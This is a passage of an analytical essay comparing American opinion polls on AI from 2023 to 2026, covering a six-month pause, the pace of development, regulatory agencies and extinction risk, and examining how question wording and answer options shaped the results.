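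YouGov repeated the plain question twice that year, again without a client. In YouGov's (2023) poll of 2,000 citizens from 1 to 5 June, 56 percent supported a six-month pause, 20 percent opposed it and 23 percent were unsure. Only 30 percent supported it strongly, compared with 41 percent in the first April poll. In the published questionnaire, the pause question comes immediately after the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, which might have made some people more likely to support a pause. In August, YouGov found 57 percent in support.

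AI Impacts' list breaks the August figure of 58 percent down into 36 percent strongly and 22 percent somewhat in support. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a post on the group's blog, mistakenly gives 58 percent as "strongly" in support, with another 22 percent somewhat. A reader who added those up would think that four in five Americans wanted a pause.

With the plain wording, support was 57 percent in April, 56 percent in June and 57 percent in August. Results this steady are unlikely to be an accident of one sample. They are weaker evidence that individual Americans had settled opinions, because overall percentages can stay steady while many people change their answers, as happened in Converse's surveys.

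The highest later figure comes from the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and other minds. In its 2023 survey on artificial intelligence, morality and sentience (AIMS), 69 percent supported a six-month pause. YouGov's June poll found support under 60 percent, but this rises to 74 percent if people who were unsure are left out. The AIMS figure may therefore be higher because the survey gave people less room to be unsure, rather than because its respondents were keener on a pause.

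All these questions were easy to agree with. The letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, but YouGov asked about "some kinds of AI development", which respondents could take to mean deepfakes, military robots or anything else they disliked. Apart from the benefits that critics mentioned in one version, YouGov's questions included no drawbacks, and six months is a short time to go without something that many people weren't using. The answers are evidence of moral support for a vague and undemanding measure, so it would be a stretch to read the 57 percent as backing for what the letter proposed.

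### Slowing down, with and without a middle option

Questions about the general pace of AI do not mention the letter or its deadline, but most of the pollsters did not offer an answer for people who are content with the present pace.

In March 2023, a few days before the letter appeared, Public First, a policy consultancy that runs its own polls, asked 2,052 people whether AI development should accelerate, slow down or continue at around the same pace. Only 33 percent wanted it to slow down, while 39 percent chose the same pace and 11 percent chose acceleration. The AIMS survey, which had 1,169 respondents according to AI Impacts, also offered a middle answer. In that survey, 49 percent thought AI development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it was too slow and 19 percent were uncertain.

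AIPI's July poll had three questions on slowing or stopping AI development, none with a middle option. One offered a choice between slowing down "the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and developing and deploying it more quickly. Another presented brief arguments, then offered a choice between "We should go slowly and deliberately" and "We should speed up development". In a third, respondents were asked whether it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed".

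Two other pollsters asked people to choose between opposing positions. Also in March, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, gave 1,194 likely voters one message in favour of slowing AI development and one against. In April, Ipsos asked whether unchecked AI development or government regulation that slows it down was the bigger risk.

| Question | For slowing | Present pace | Other side | No side taken | Slowing's share of those who took a side |
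|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With a middle option* | | | | | |
| Public First: slow, same or accelerate | 33% | 39% | 11% | 17% | 75% |
| AIMS: too fast, fine or too slow | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 95% |
| *Without a middle option* | | | | | |
| AIPI: slow down or go more quickly | 72% | not offered | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| AIPI: "slowly and deliberately" or speed up | 82% | not offered | 8% | 10% | 91% |
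| AIPI: good if stopped or significantly slowed | 62% | not offered | 26% | 12% | 70% |
| Data for Progress: message for or against slowing | 56% | not offered | 35% | 9% | 62% |
| Ipsos: unchecked AI or slowing by regulation as the bigger risk | 75% | not offered | 21% | 4% | 78% |

A majority favored slowing down in all five questions without a middle option, but in neither of the two questions with one. Slowing down still had more support than the other side in all seven, with at least 62 percent among people who took a side. Presser and Schuman found the same pattern in their experiments, where a middle option drew people from both sides and left the balance between them largely unchanged.

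By a rough calculation, the lack of a middle option could alone account for most of the gap between AIPI's large majority for slowing AI development and the third of the public that Public First found. If AIPI had added "the present pace" to its shortest question, 39 percent of respondents might have chosen it, as in Public First's poll. If they had come from both sides in proportion to their size, AIPI's 72 to 12 would have become about 39 to 6. Public First found 33 to 11, so differences in date, sample and wording would have to explain only the remaining few points.

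The calculation is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because the seven results come from five organisations that interviewed different kinds of people over several months. Public First also did its polling before the pause letter and the May statement had made AI risk a regular news story. A split-ballot test would show how much of the gap is due to the middle answer.

The AIPI poll does show signs of the missing middle, though. Only 12 percent of respondents wanted AI developed more quickly, but 26 percent disagreed that it would be good to stop or significantly slow it. At least 14 percent must therefore have opposed a serious slowdown without wanting acceleration. On the shortest question, many of them presumably chose "slow down" because it was the closer of the two answers to their view.

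In the AIMS survey, 69 percent of respondents supported a pause, while 49 percent thought development was too fast. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them backed a pause without calling the pace too fast. Those answers can be consistent, since a person who is unsure about the pace may still think a pause would do no harm. But such a person is going along with a suggestion, and campaigners would overstate her view if they counted her in a majority alarmed by the speed of AI.

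#### The present pace as an answer

Opponents of regulation could object that AIPI inflated its majority by leaving out the most popular answer. AIPI could reply that people who know little about AI may choose "around the same pace" because it sounds safe, without knowing how fast that pace is. AI was developing unusually fast in March 2023. In the same Public First poll, 42 percent said that it was developing faster than they had expected, and only 6 percent said slower.

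I would not discard the middle answers on that ground, because 17 percent of Public First's respondents took none of the three positions, which suggests that people without an opinion did not have to pick the middle one.

 

Both supporters and opponents of a slowdown can also cite the Public First figures. Adding the middle group to those who wanted a slowdown gives 72 percent who did not want AI to accelerate, the same share that favored slowing down in AIPI's poll, while adding it to those who wanted acceleration gives 50 percent who did not want a slowdown. None of these polls found much support for speeding AI up, but a majority for slowing it down was not assured when respondents could choose to leave things as they were.

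#### Differences among the two-sided questions

Even in polls without a middle option, support for slowing down ranged from 56 to 82 percent. The wording of AIPI's answer option partly explains its 82 percent. "Slowly and deliberately" describes care as well as speed, and it doesn't require AI to go any slower than it already was, so a person who was happy with the existing pace could sincerely choose it.

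Data for Progress also gave respondents arguments for both sides, and its result was the closest of the seven, 56% to 35%. Presenting both sides therefore doesn't by itself produce a large margin for caution, because the margin depends on how strong the opposing case is. AI Impacts warns that Data for Progress may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results. It thinks Public First may have an agenda too, so both are less neutral comparisons for AIPI than YouGov or Ipsos.

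The Ipsos question is the least direct, because someone who fears unchecked development may want safety tests or labels without wanting to slow AI development. Its 75 percent result is better evidence that respondents prefer some control to none than that they want slower development.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with one-sided statements, could also have inflated some of these results. The AIMS survey allows a rough estimate of the effect because it asked both whether people supported government regulation that slows AI development and whether they opposed it. On the first question, 71 percent supported it. On the second, 37 percent opposed it, so at most 63 percent could have been in favor. Averaging 71 and 63, as Hill and Roberts's method would, gives 67 percent. By this estimate, acquiescence added about 4 points, far less than the effect the middle option seems to have had.

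#### AIPI's figure of 72 to 8

The 72 to 8 split in AIPI's launch release matches none of its three questions. Whoever drafted the release more likely combined parts of two questions than mistyped 82 as 72. The release gives 72 percent twice, once for slowing AI's "development and usage", which resembles the "development and deployment" in the shortest question. Its phrase about speeding up development matches the answer that 8 percent chose in the longer question.

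The mistake made the result look like nine to one, which was more lopsided than the short question's six to one but less lopsided than the longer question's real result of about ten to one.

### Bans and competition with China

Support for a pause did not extend to stopping AI research altogether. In Public First's 2023 poll, 24 percent thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48 percent thought it was a bad one. Rethink Priorities likewise expected "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions, because its respondents were more likely to expect good than harm from AI.

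Public support for a ban appears to depend on what would be banned. The AIMS survey found more support than the earlier question about "new research into AI", with 63 percent in favour of banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans and 64 percent in favour of a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. New research into AI includes work on medicine and other uses that people like, while few people have asked for a machine smarter than humans. Public First's 2024 survey of Americans, reported by Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), found a similar difference. Only 23 percent thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, but a ban on AI research was again one of the few policies that more people called bad than good.

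By then, 51 percent said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, up from 42 percent a year before. Even so, when Public First asked Americans to choose, 43 percent preferred keeping the United States at the technological frontier, while 35 percent preferred prioritising responsible development, even if that meant other countries such as China taking the lead. Both parties were divided on the question.

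This question is slanted in the opposite direction from AIPI's. It gives responsibility a downside and staying at the frontier none, and it makes the two sound incompatible. The sympathies around this survey also differed from those of the pause campaign. In the report's foreword, the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, hoped that public support for AI would grow as people realised that their worst fears had not come true.

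The possibility that a pause could benefit a rival is a real concern in the debate, but the 2023 questions on pausing and pace did not mention it. More respondents favored slowing down than speeding up in every question about pace alone, but caution trailed by 8 points in the one question that named a rival who might benefit. "Responsible development" is not the same as slowing down, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier ones, but it suggests that some respondents supported slowing down only if everyone else did too.

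### From 2023 to 2026

The survey question about a six-month pause is out of date. A pause that began with the letter would have ended in September 2023, and a threshold set at GPT-4 means little now that newer systems have passed it. The 2023 percentages measure reactions to that proposal at that time, so they are a poor guide to how Americans would view a different pause in 2026.

The cautious mood seems to have largely lasted, judging by a related question that YouGov has repeated. In August 2023, 52 percent of citizens wanted AI to be much more regulated and 26 percent somewhat more. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, again in its own name, the figures were 48 and 27 percent, and only 4 percent wanted less regulation.

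YouGov's question about regulation also had a middle option, "no change in regulation", but just 9 percent chose it in 2026. Offering a middle option therefore doesn't always eliminate a majority for caution, though people can want stricter rules for a technology without wanting it to arrive later. One reason so few chose the middle option may be that YouGov's scale included "somewhat more regulated", which gave people with moderate views an alternative to no change. Public First's respondents could choose only between slowing AI down and keeping its pace, with no option for slowing it a little.

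## Polls on regulation and harm by independent survey houses

At least six pollsters asked Americans in 2023 about a federal agency to regulate AI, so these results can be compared more closely than those from the varied questions on slowing AI down. Support ranged from 50 to 70 percent. AIPI's 56 percent was towards the low end, but AIPI also recorded the least opposition, at 14 percent. Its launch release gave only the ratio of support to opposition.

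### A federal agency for AI

Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) was the first to ask about an agency that would regulate AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices", in a telephone poll of 805 adults from 26 to 30 January. The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Public First and Rethink Priorities made the same comparison, but Public First asked whether the agency was a good or bad idea rather than whether people supported it.

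Data for Progress described the agency without mentioning the FDA. Kacholia explains in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* that AI experts would staff the agency and that it could respond quickly to new developments. In the same poll, 55 percent of voters had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT, so many probably knew little about the subject beyond what the pollster told them.

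AIPI asked about "a federal agency regulating the use of artificial intelligence". In September the polling firm SSRS asked 1,006 adults a question with nearly the same wording for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023). The sponsor, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, itself advocates antimonopoly rules for large technology companies, but its question about the agency contained no argument for them.

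| Poll, 2023 | Respondents | FDA comparison | For | Against | No side taken | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | 805 adults, telephone | yes | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Public First, March | 2,052 people, online | yes | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | 1,194 likely voters, online | no | 62% | 27% | 11% | 70% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults, online | yes | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |
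| AIPI, July | 1,001 voters, online | no | 56% | 14% | 30% | 80% |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September | 1,006 adults | no | 62% | 38% | 0% | 62% |

The last column shows support as a percentage of respondents who took a side. This is 80 percent for AIPI (56 out of 70) and 57 percent for Monmouth (55 out of 96). Overall support was almost identical in the two polls, but opposition was 27 points lower in the AIPI poll, and the share who took no side was 26 points higher.

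Monmouth's interviewers offered only "favor" and "oppose", and recorded a don't-know if the respondent volunteered one. AIPI's respondents could say they were unsure. Someone with no view on a new agency may well say no when she has only two choices, because that leaves things as they are. If she can choose "not sure" instead, opposition falls even though no one has come to support the agency. AIPI reported support "by a more than 3:1 margin", which is accurate and even understated, since 56 to 14 is four to one. But a reader who sees only the ratio would not guess that 44 percent did not express support. With the same level of support, Monmouth's margin was about 1.3 to one.

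For this to explain the whole gap, nearly all of AIPI's unsure voters would have to lean against the agency. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator poll suggests that most of them might, because it used nearly the same wording as AIPI's but allowed only two answers. Support was 6 points higher than in AIPI's poll and opposition was 24 points higher, as if four in five unsure voters had said no when they had to choose. That would be unusual, because in most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, people who opted out would have split much like everyone else, which here would mean about 80 to 20 in favor. A split-ballot test could settle this, but none of these pollsters ran one on the agency.

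The other differences between the polls explain less. The share in the last column rises with every poll from January to July, as AI became a bigger news story, but drops to 62 percent in September, so the polls don't show steady growth in support. The FDA comparison had no consistent effect either. The share was 57, 68 and 77 percent in the three polls that used it, and 62, 70 and 80 percent in the three that didn't.

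Republicans account for much of the variation. Monmouth found that 36 percent of them backed the agency in January, and Vanderbilt found 54 percent in September, while AIPI reported two-to-one support. Support among Democrats differed less, at 70 percent in Monmouth's poll and 76 percent in Vanderbilt's. But Monmouth's full sample had a margin of error of 5.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 300 would give, and the margin for its Republicans would be roughly 11 points.

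Monmouth is the only one of the first five pollsters with no suspected stake, since AI Impacts warns that Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may all have agendas. AI Impacts also lists a poll by an independent house, Ipsos, that more closely matches AIPI's. In late April, Ipsos asked 1,120 people about ten possible government actions, including an "oversight body specifically dedicated to AI". 69 percent supported this body and 18 percent opposed it, which is 79 percent support among those who took a side. A pollster without a campaigning client therefore found a ratio close to AIPI's four to one.

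### Good against harm

Monmouth's and Rethink Priorities' results differed much more on whether AI would benefit society. In January, 9 percent of Monmouth's respondents expected more good than harm, while 41 percent expected more harm and 46 percent about equal amounts. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48 percent expected more good, 31 percent more harm and 19 percent an even balance. It called this its largest departure from earlier polls and was not sure of the cause.

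It suggested that Monmouth may have interviewed fewer people, but a margin of error of 5.7 points cannot produce a gap of 39. It also mentioned the time between the polls, which is no more convincing because Monmouth's own figures had barely moved in eight years. In 2015, 11 percent expected more good than harm and 42 percent expected more harm than good. A surge of optimism in under three months, during which the pause letter was published, would be very odd.

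The answer options matter more. Monmouth offered three answers, whereas Rethink Priorities offered several degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly towards good could say so without having to choose between "good" and "about equal". Even if the whole 27-point difference in the middle group came from such people, Monmouth's 9 percent would rise only to 36, 12 points below Rethink Priorities' figure, and the 10-point difference in the pessimistic group would remain unexplained.

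Rethink Priorities also suggested that Monmouth had described AI in a way that brought hostile machines to mind. Just before the question, Monmouth's interviewers said that people sometimes refer to AI as computers "being able to think for themselves". The question then began, "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". Respondents were in effect judging an imaginary thinking machine, although 60 percent had already heard of products such as ChatGPT.

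Another Monmouth question provides a rough check on this. Monmouth asked whether machines "with the ability to think for themselves" would help or hurt people's quality of life, and the interviewers read out no middle answer. Thirty-four percent said help and 56 percent said hurt. The question was about quality of life rather than society as a whole, but the result shows that the phrase does not always reduce optimism to 9 percent. Among those who took a side, 18 percent were positive on Monmouth's society question, 38 percent on its quality-of-life question and 61 percent in Rethink Priorities' poll. The missing gradations and the description of AI could each account for much of the difference.

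Surveying people online may explain some of the rest. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results for how often people use the internet and found little change, but how much people like new software is harder to adjust for.

Polls by other survey houses fall throughout this range. In April 2023, live interviewers for Fox News telephoned 1,004 registered voters, of whom 38 percent called AI a good thing for society and 46 percent a bad thing, according to AI Impacts. In Gallup's 2017 mail survey with Northeastern University, 79 percent said that AI was already having a positive effect on life. None of these percentages can be taken by itself as the share of Americans who think AI does good.

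### Concern and regulation in 2023

Pew Research Center and AIPI asked similar questions about whether people felt more concerned or more excited about AI. According to AI Impacts' list, 52 percent of Pew's respondents in August 2023 were more concerned and 10 percent more excited, compared with 38 and 15 percent the year before. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 62 percent were concerned and 21 percent excited. Among people who leaned one way, however, 84 percent of Pew's respondents were concerned, compared with 75 percent of AIPI's.

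The middle answers probably explain this. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, which suits anyone with mixed feelings. Only 16 percent chose AIPI's middle answer, "totally neutral", which fits only people with hardly any feelings on the matter.

The same AI Impacts list shows that 76 percent of voters polled by Fox thought it very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 39 percent had at least some confidence that it could do so properly. In June, Ipsos found that 27 percent trusted the federal government to regulate AI and 72 percent did not. Pew Research Center's *Democrats and Republicans alike are more concerned about insufficient government regulation* (2023) reported that both parties worried more about too little regulation of chatbots than about too much.

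Independent results were not always so strong. Morning Consult (2023) asked 2,212 adults in April about additional regulation of AI companies and found only a plurality, not a majority, in favour. By contrast, 82 percent had agreed in November 2022 that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", in a poll by the polling firm Harris and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation (MITRE, *Harris AI Poll*). Few people would disagree with adequate protection for themselves, so the wording helped to produce the large majority even though no campaign for caution on AI had commissioned the poll.

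### Pew and Ipsos in 2025

In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on AI, with 42 percent saying that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41 percent saying the reverse. The same year, Pew found 50 percent concerned about AI and 10 percent excited. The results are compatible, because a person can find AI useful on balance and still worry about it.

The questions also differed in focus. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which brings to mind things people use themselves, whereas Pew asked how people felt about AI's growing place in daily life. Second Raven tested this in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* by putting the Ipsos statement to 500 adults on 30 October 2025 and then having an AI interviewer ask what they had in mind when they answered.

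Most respondents had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as whether it saved them time. Of these, 62 percent agreed that the benefits were greater and 10 percent disagreed. Another 36 percent of respondents had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Of these, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not assign people to think about one thing or the other. Respondents who already disliked AI may have mentioned society because it gave them the best reasons. Second Raven also did not reproduce the even split it was meant to explain, since 50 percent of its whole sample agreed and 20 percent disagreed.

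Public First's 2024 survey shows a similar divide without relying on people's accounts of their own thinking. ITIF (2024) reported that the country was evenly divided on whether AI would be good or bad for society. Asked about their own lives, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to make things better, 22 percent expected it to make things worse, and 33 percent expected no impact, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

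### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

Americans remain worried about AI even as more of them use it. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49 percent used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* quotes a Pew researcher who described Americans as still "highly skeptical" of AI and its effect on society. Trust in US regulation of AI also remains weak. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44 percent of respondents trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, and 47 percent had little or no trust.

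The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 68 percent of 1,320 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said about the right amount, and 8 percent said too much. Thirty-nine percent expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, 18 percent expected it to be positive, and 35 percent expected it to be equally positive and negative.

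Those figures had barely changed since the spring, when 65 percent said too little and 42 percent expected a negative effect. Individuals were also fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.64 between their two answers about AI's effect on the country. That is higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 that led Converse to suspect non-attitudes, although Annenberg asked again after only four months and Converse's interviews were two or four years apart, which favors the newer survey. Even so, most of these people can't have been answering at random.

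Opinion also depended heavily on what AI was used for, so a single overall rating of AI combines very different views. In the spring, 57 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 percent expected a negative one. In the summer, only 6 percent expected a positive effect on privacy and data security, and 69 percent expected a negative one.

Party differences vary with the question. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said that the government had done too little. But in a Vanderbilt University poll that spring, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Some Republicans in the Annenberg survey may have been reluctant to answer "too little" because it would mean criticising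 a Republican administration.

Fox News has found larger majorities. In May 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 40 percent of voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37 percent thought it very urgent. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in Fox's December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Caution had trailed in Public First's 2024 question about China, which, unlike Fox's, attached a downside to caution.

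### Opinion after hearing both sides

Nearly all of these surveys recorded first reactions. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation instead briefs people on a proposal and has them rate arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. Its 2025 survey of 1,202 adults is the closest thing available to a test of informed opinion. According to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material.

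The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opened with a briefing on AI's possible benefits, including new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth, and on its errors and misuse. The first proposal would require the government or an approved third party to test an AI program before companies could use it for decisions such as loans, hiring or medical coverage. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides.

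One opposing argument was that so much caution would hurt innovation, and 60 percent found it convincing. Since 83 percent had found the first supporting argument convincing, at least 43 percent found both convincing. People who accept arguments from both sides may just be agreeable, so the final decision matters more than the ratings. In the end, 79 percent favoured the tests and 20 percent opposed them.

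The other four domestic proposals had similar support. Government audits of programs already in use had 78 percent support, and 74 percent of respondents supported having companies disclose to the government how they trained their programs. Labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, had 80 percent support, as did a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements.

Some of this support was lukewarm. The Program for Public Consultation also asked respondents to rate each proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". While 79 percent favoured the pre-release tests, only 70 percent rated them above 5, so at least 9 percent of respondents favoured the tests but found them just tolerable or worse.

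The arguments shown to respondents were also not perfectly balanced. Supporters' arguments included vivid cases, such as a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom then lost their homes. Opponents' arguments were mostly abstract, and one included the concession that new technology brings "some hiccups". The respondents came from opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9 percent. But respondents did see the case against regulation, and majorities of 59 to 69 percent found it convincing where AI makes decisions about people's lives.

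An earlier Maryland survey, from February 2024, found that 74 percent of 3,610 registered voters, including 68 percent of Republicans, backed a federal agency for AI after considering arguments on both sides (Program for Public Consultation, *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This is better evidence of support than AIPI's ratio because it does not depend on how many people were unsure.

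### Whether advocates' results were out of line

In 2023, Ipsos asked about several measures that resemble AIPI's proposals. AI Impacts' list includes both sets of results, with support first and opposition second.

| Measure | AIPI, July | Ipsos, April or July |
|---|---|---|
| Agency or oversight body for AI | 56–14 | 69–18 |
| Licences (AIPI added safety evaluations and audits) | 64–13 | 74–12 |
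| Safety or security checks before release | 65–11 | 77–14 |
| Marking AI-made images or content | 76–9 | 76–15 |

AIPI found no more support than Ipsos on any of the four questions, even though its respondents read arguments before answering the last three. It found slightly less opposition on three of the four. The comparison is inexact because Ipsos's questions on release checks and marking content asked about voluntary commitments by companies, which are easier to support than legal requirements. But when Ipsos asked whether Congress should make such commitments law, 71 percent agreed and 16 percent disagreed.

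AIPI's results on regulation therefore fell within the range that independent survey houses found, and its support figures were often near the low end. AIPI exaggerated the consensus mainly by reporting ratios that left out undecided respondents.

The pattern seems to have lasted. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68 percent of respondents in a 2026 AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll backed a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. The same share of Annenberg's respondents thought the government had done too little, though the questions differ. AIPI has also begun to test its results more rigorously. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each and asked several questions in more than one form.

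Support for regulation is weak evidence of which dangers people have in mind. Maryland's five domestic proposals dealt with biased decisions, stolen data and faked videos, and a person could favour all five without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

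## Polls on human extinction from AI

In the spring and summer of 2023, polls measured very different levels of concern among Americans about extinction from AI, depending on the question. Four percent picked AI from a list as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 70 percent of voters surveyed by AIPI agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other pollsters asked how likely extinction was, and their results fell between these figures or could not be put on the same scale.

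### Agreement with the May 2023 sentence

Three pollsters asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement within eight weeks of its publication. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked about it on 2 and 3 June, YouGov asked on its own behalf from 1 to 5 June, and AIPI included it in its July poll. The YouGov and AIPI figures below come from AI Impacts' list.

| Poll, 2023 | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Agree, among those who took a side |
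|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June | 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% | 15% | 69% |
| YouGov, June | 2,000 citizens | 55% | 18% | 27% | 75% |
| AIPI, July | 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% | 19% | 86% |

YouGov did the interviewing for both of the last two polls, about six weeks apart, but agreement was 15 points higher in the one commissioned by AIPI, a campaigning group. AIPI's poll included only voters, who are probably more willing than other citizens to take a position on public questions. That could explain why fewer of them were undecided, but a more opinionated sample should also have disagreed more, and AIPI's disagreed less.

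The earlier questions are a better explanation. If AI Impacts' summary follows the order of the questionnaires, AIPI's voters had already rated the chance of an accidental catastrophe and their concern about a threat to the human race, and had read several brief arguments, while YouGov's respondents had only considered AI's effects on society and jobs. An earlier question about President Bush moved one of Pew's results by 10 points, so a long series of questions about danger might well move another poll's result by 15.

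Rethink Priorities recorded the most disagreement. It offered a neutral answer, which 12 percent chose, and randomly varied whether the agreeing or disagreeing answers came first. Its respondents again came from Prolific and may have been more familiar with AI than most adults. When it asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, 58 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it, so replacing "agree" with "support" barely changed the size of the majority. This doesn't rule out acquiescence, because respondents saw the same sentence both times and none of the three pollsters tested a statement expressing the opposite view.

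The sentence is about priorities, so a person can reject it and still believe in the danger. Young adults seem to have done this. In YouGov's April poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. But Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the sentence among people aged 18 to 24. Many of them may have thought other dangers deserved more attention. Rethink Priorities also noted that people who reject the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may still support action on AI.

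#### The sentence in nine countries

In October 2023 the British polling firm Deltapoll asked between 1,090 and 1,164 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, about the sentence. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned the survey ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit, according to the Centre's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023).

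Agreement ranged from 40 percent in Germany to 56 percent in South Korea, and disagreement was no higher than 13 percent in any country. So at least 31 percent in every country took neither side, more than in any of the three American polls. American agreement was at most 56 percent, at least 14 points below AIPI's figure.

The client had a stake in the answers, although it was not a campaign group. Britain was then preparing to set up a government-backed institute to test powerful AI, and the same survey asked about such an institute. Support ranged from 51 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Italy. In the Centre's summary, the sentence also lacks the words "from AI". If respondents saw that version, they were judging whether the risk of extinction from any cause should be a priority. But the words may just as well have been left out of the summary by mistake.

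### How likely people thought extinction was

In March 2023, Public First asked how great the risk was that an advanced AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The median answer was 1 percent. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median was 15 percent. Rethink Priorities asked about a period about 23 years shorter, so its median should have been slightly lower if the two samples had held the same beliefs.

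Public First offered six answers, of which 1 percent was the third-lowest. A respondent who thinks extinction unlikely but possible can choose among several small numbers, and the list makes small numbers look like normal answers. The median of 1 percent is only the answer that the middle respondent ticked, which means at least half chose 1 percent or less.

Respondents to Rethink Priorities' poll had to supply a percentage themselves. Few people think in fractions of a percent, so someone with a vague sense that extinction is unlikely could easily write 5 or 10. Someone who has no idea may write 50, meaning only that it could go either way. Such answers raise the median without reflecting greater fear.

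The spread of the answers supports this explanation. The most common answer was around 1 percent, which matches Public First's median, and 13 percent of adults would have answered exactly zero. But the mean was 26 percent, and since the lower half of respondents averaged at most 15 percent, the upper half must have averaged at least 37 percent. Rethink Priorities cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was around 5 to 10 percent. It is hard to believe that half of the public had considered the matter and arrived at estimates several times higher than the researchers'.

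Rethink Priorities itself cautioned that respondents may not understand what their percentages imply and that the answer options could strongly affect the result. It recommended publishing the whole distribution instead of a single summary figure. With only a single figure, a campaigner could accurately report 26 percent and an opponent 1 percent.

#### Words in place of numbers

Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked about extinction using a verbal scale. It estimated that 9 percent of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 percent within 50 years. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer for both periods. In its June report, Rethink Priorities said 66 percent had given that answer but did not specify the period.

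Both surveys drew on Prolific, so the kind of people interviewed can't explain why 66 percent said "not at all likely" in April but only 13 percent would have said zero in June. The longer period in the June question accounts for some of the difference, and wording probably accounts for much of the rest. In everyday speech, an event with a 2 percent chance is "not at all likely," even though 2 percent is an enormous risk in an argument about human extinction. A respondent who puts the risk at 2 percent therefore looks dismissive on the verbal scale and alarmed on the numerical one.

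Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their views. Some might deny thinking extinction is likely to avoid seeming unhinged, or claim to think so to avoid seeming naive. The pollster asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13 percent and the average was 18 percent, while 9 percent of respondents said they thought so themselves. Slight embarrassment about admitting this view could explain the gap, but respondents may also have guessed badly.

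In April, YouGov asked how likely it was that AI would end the human race, without setting a deadline, and 44 percent of respondents said very or somewhat likely. That is twice the share Rethink Priorities found when it asked about the next 50 years. A person who expects AI to destroy humanity in the year 3000 could consistently answer yes to YouGov and no to Rethink Priorities.

More recently, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, a lower figure than YouGov's.

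### AI beside other threats

When Rethink Priorities asked respondents in its April survey to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 4 percent chose AI, the lowest share for any option. Nuclear war came first with 42 percent, followed by climate change. Asteroids also ranked above AI, as did pandemics, with 8 percent.

YouGov asked respondents to rate separately how likely each of nine threats was to wipe out humanity. Seventy percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do so, and 67 percent thought the same of a world war. AI ranked seventh, ahead of only a global inability to have children (36 percent) and an alien invasion (25 percent).

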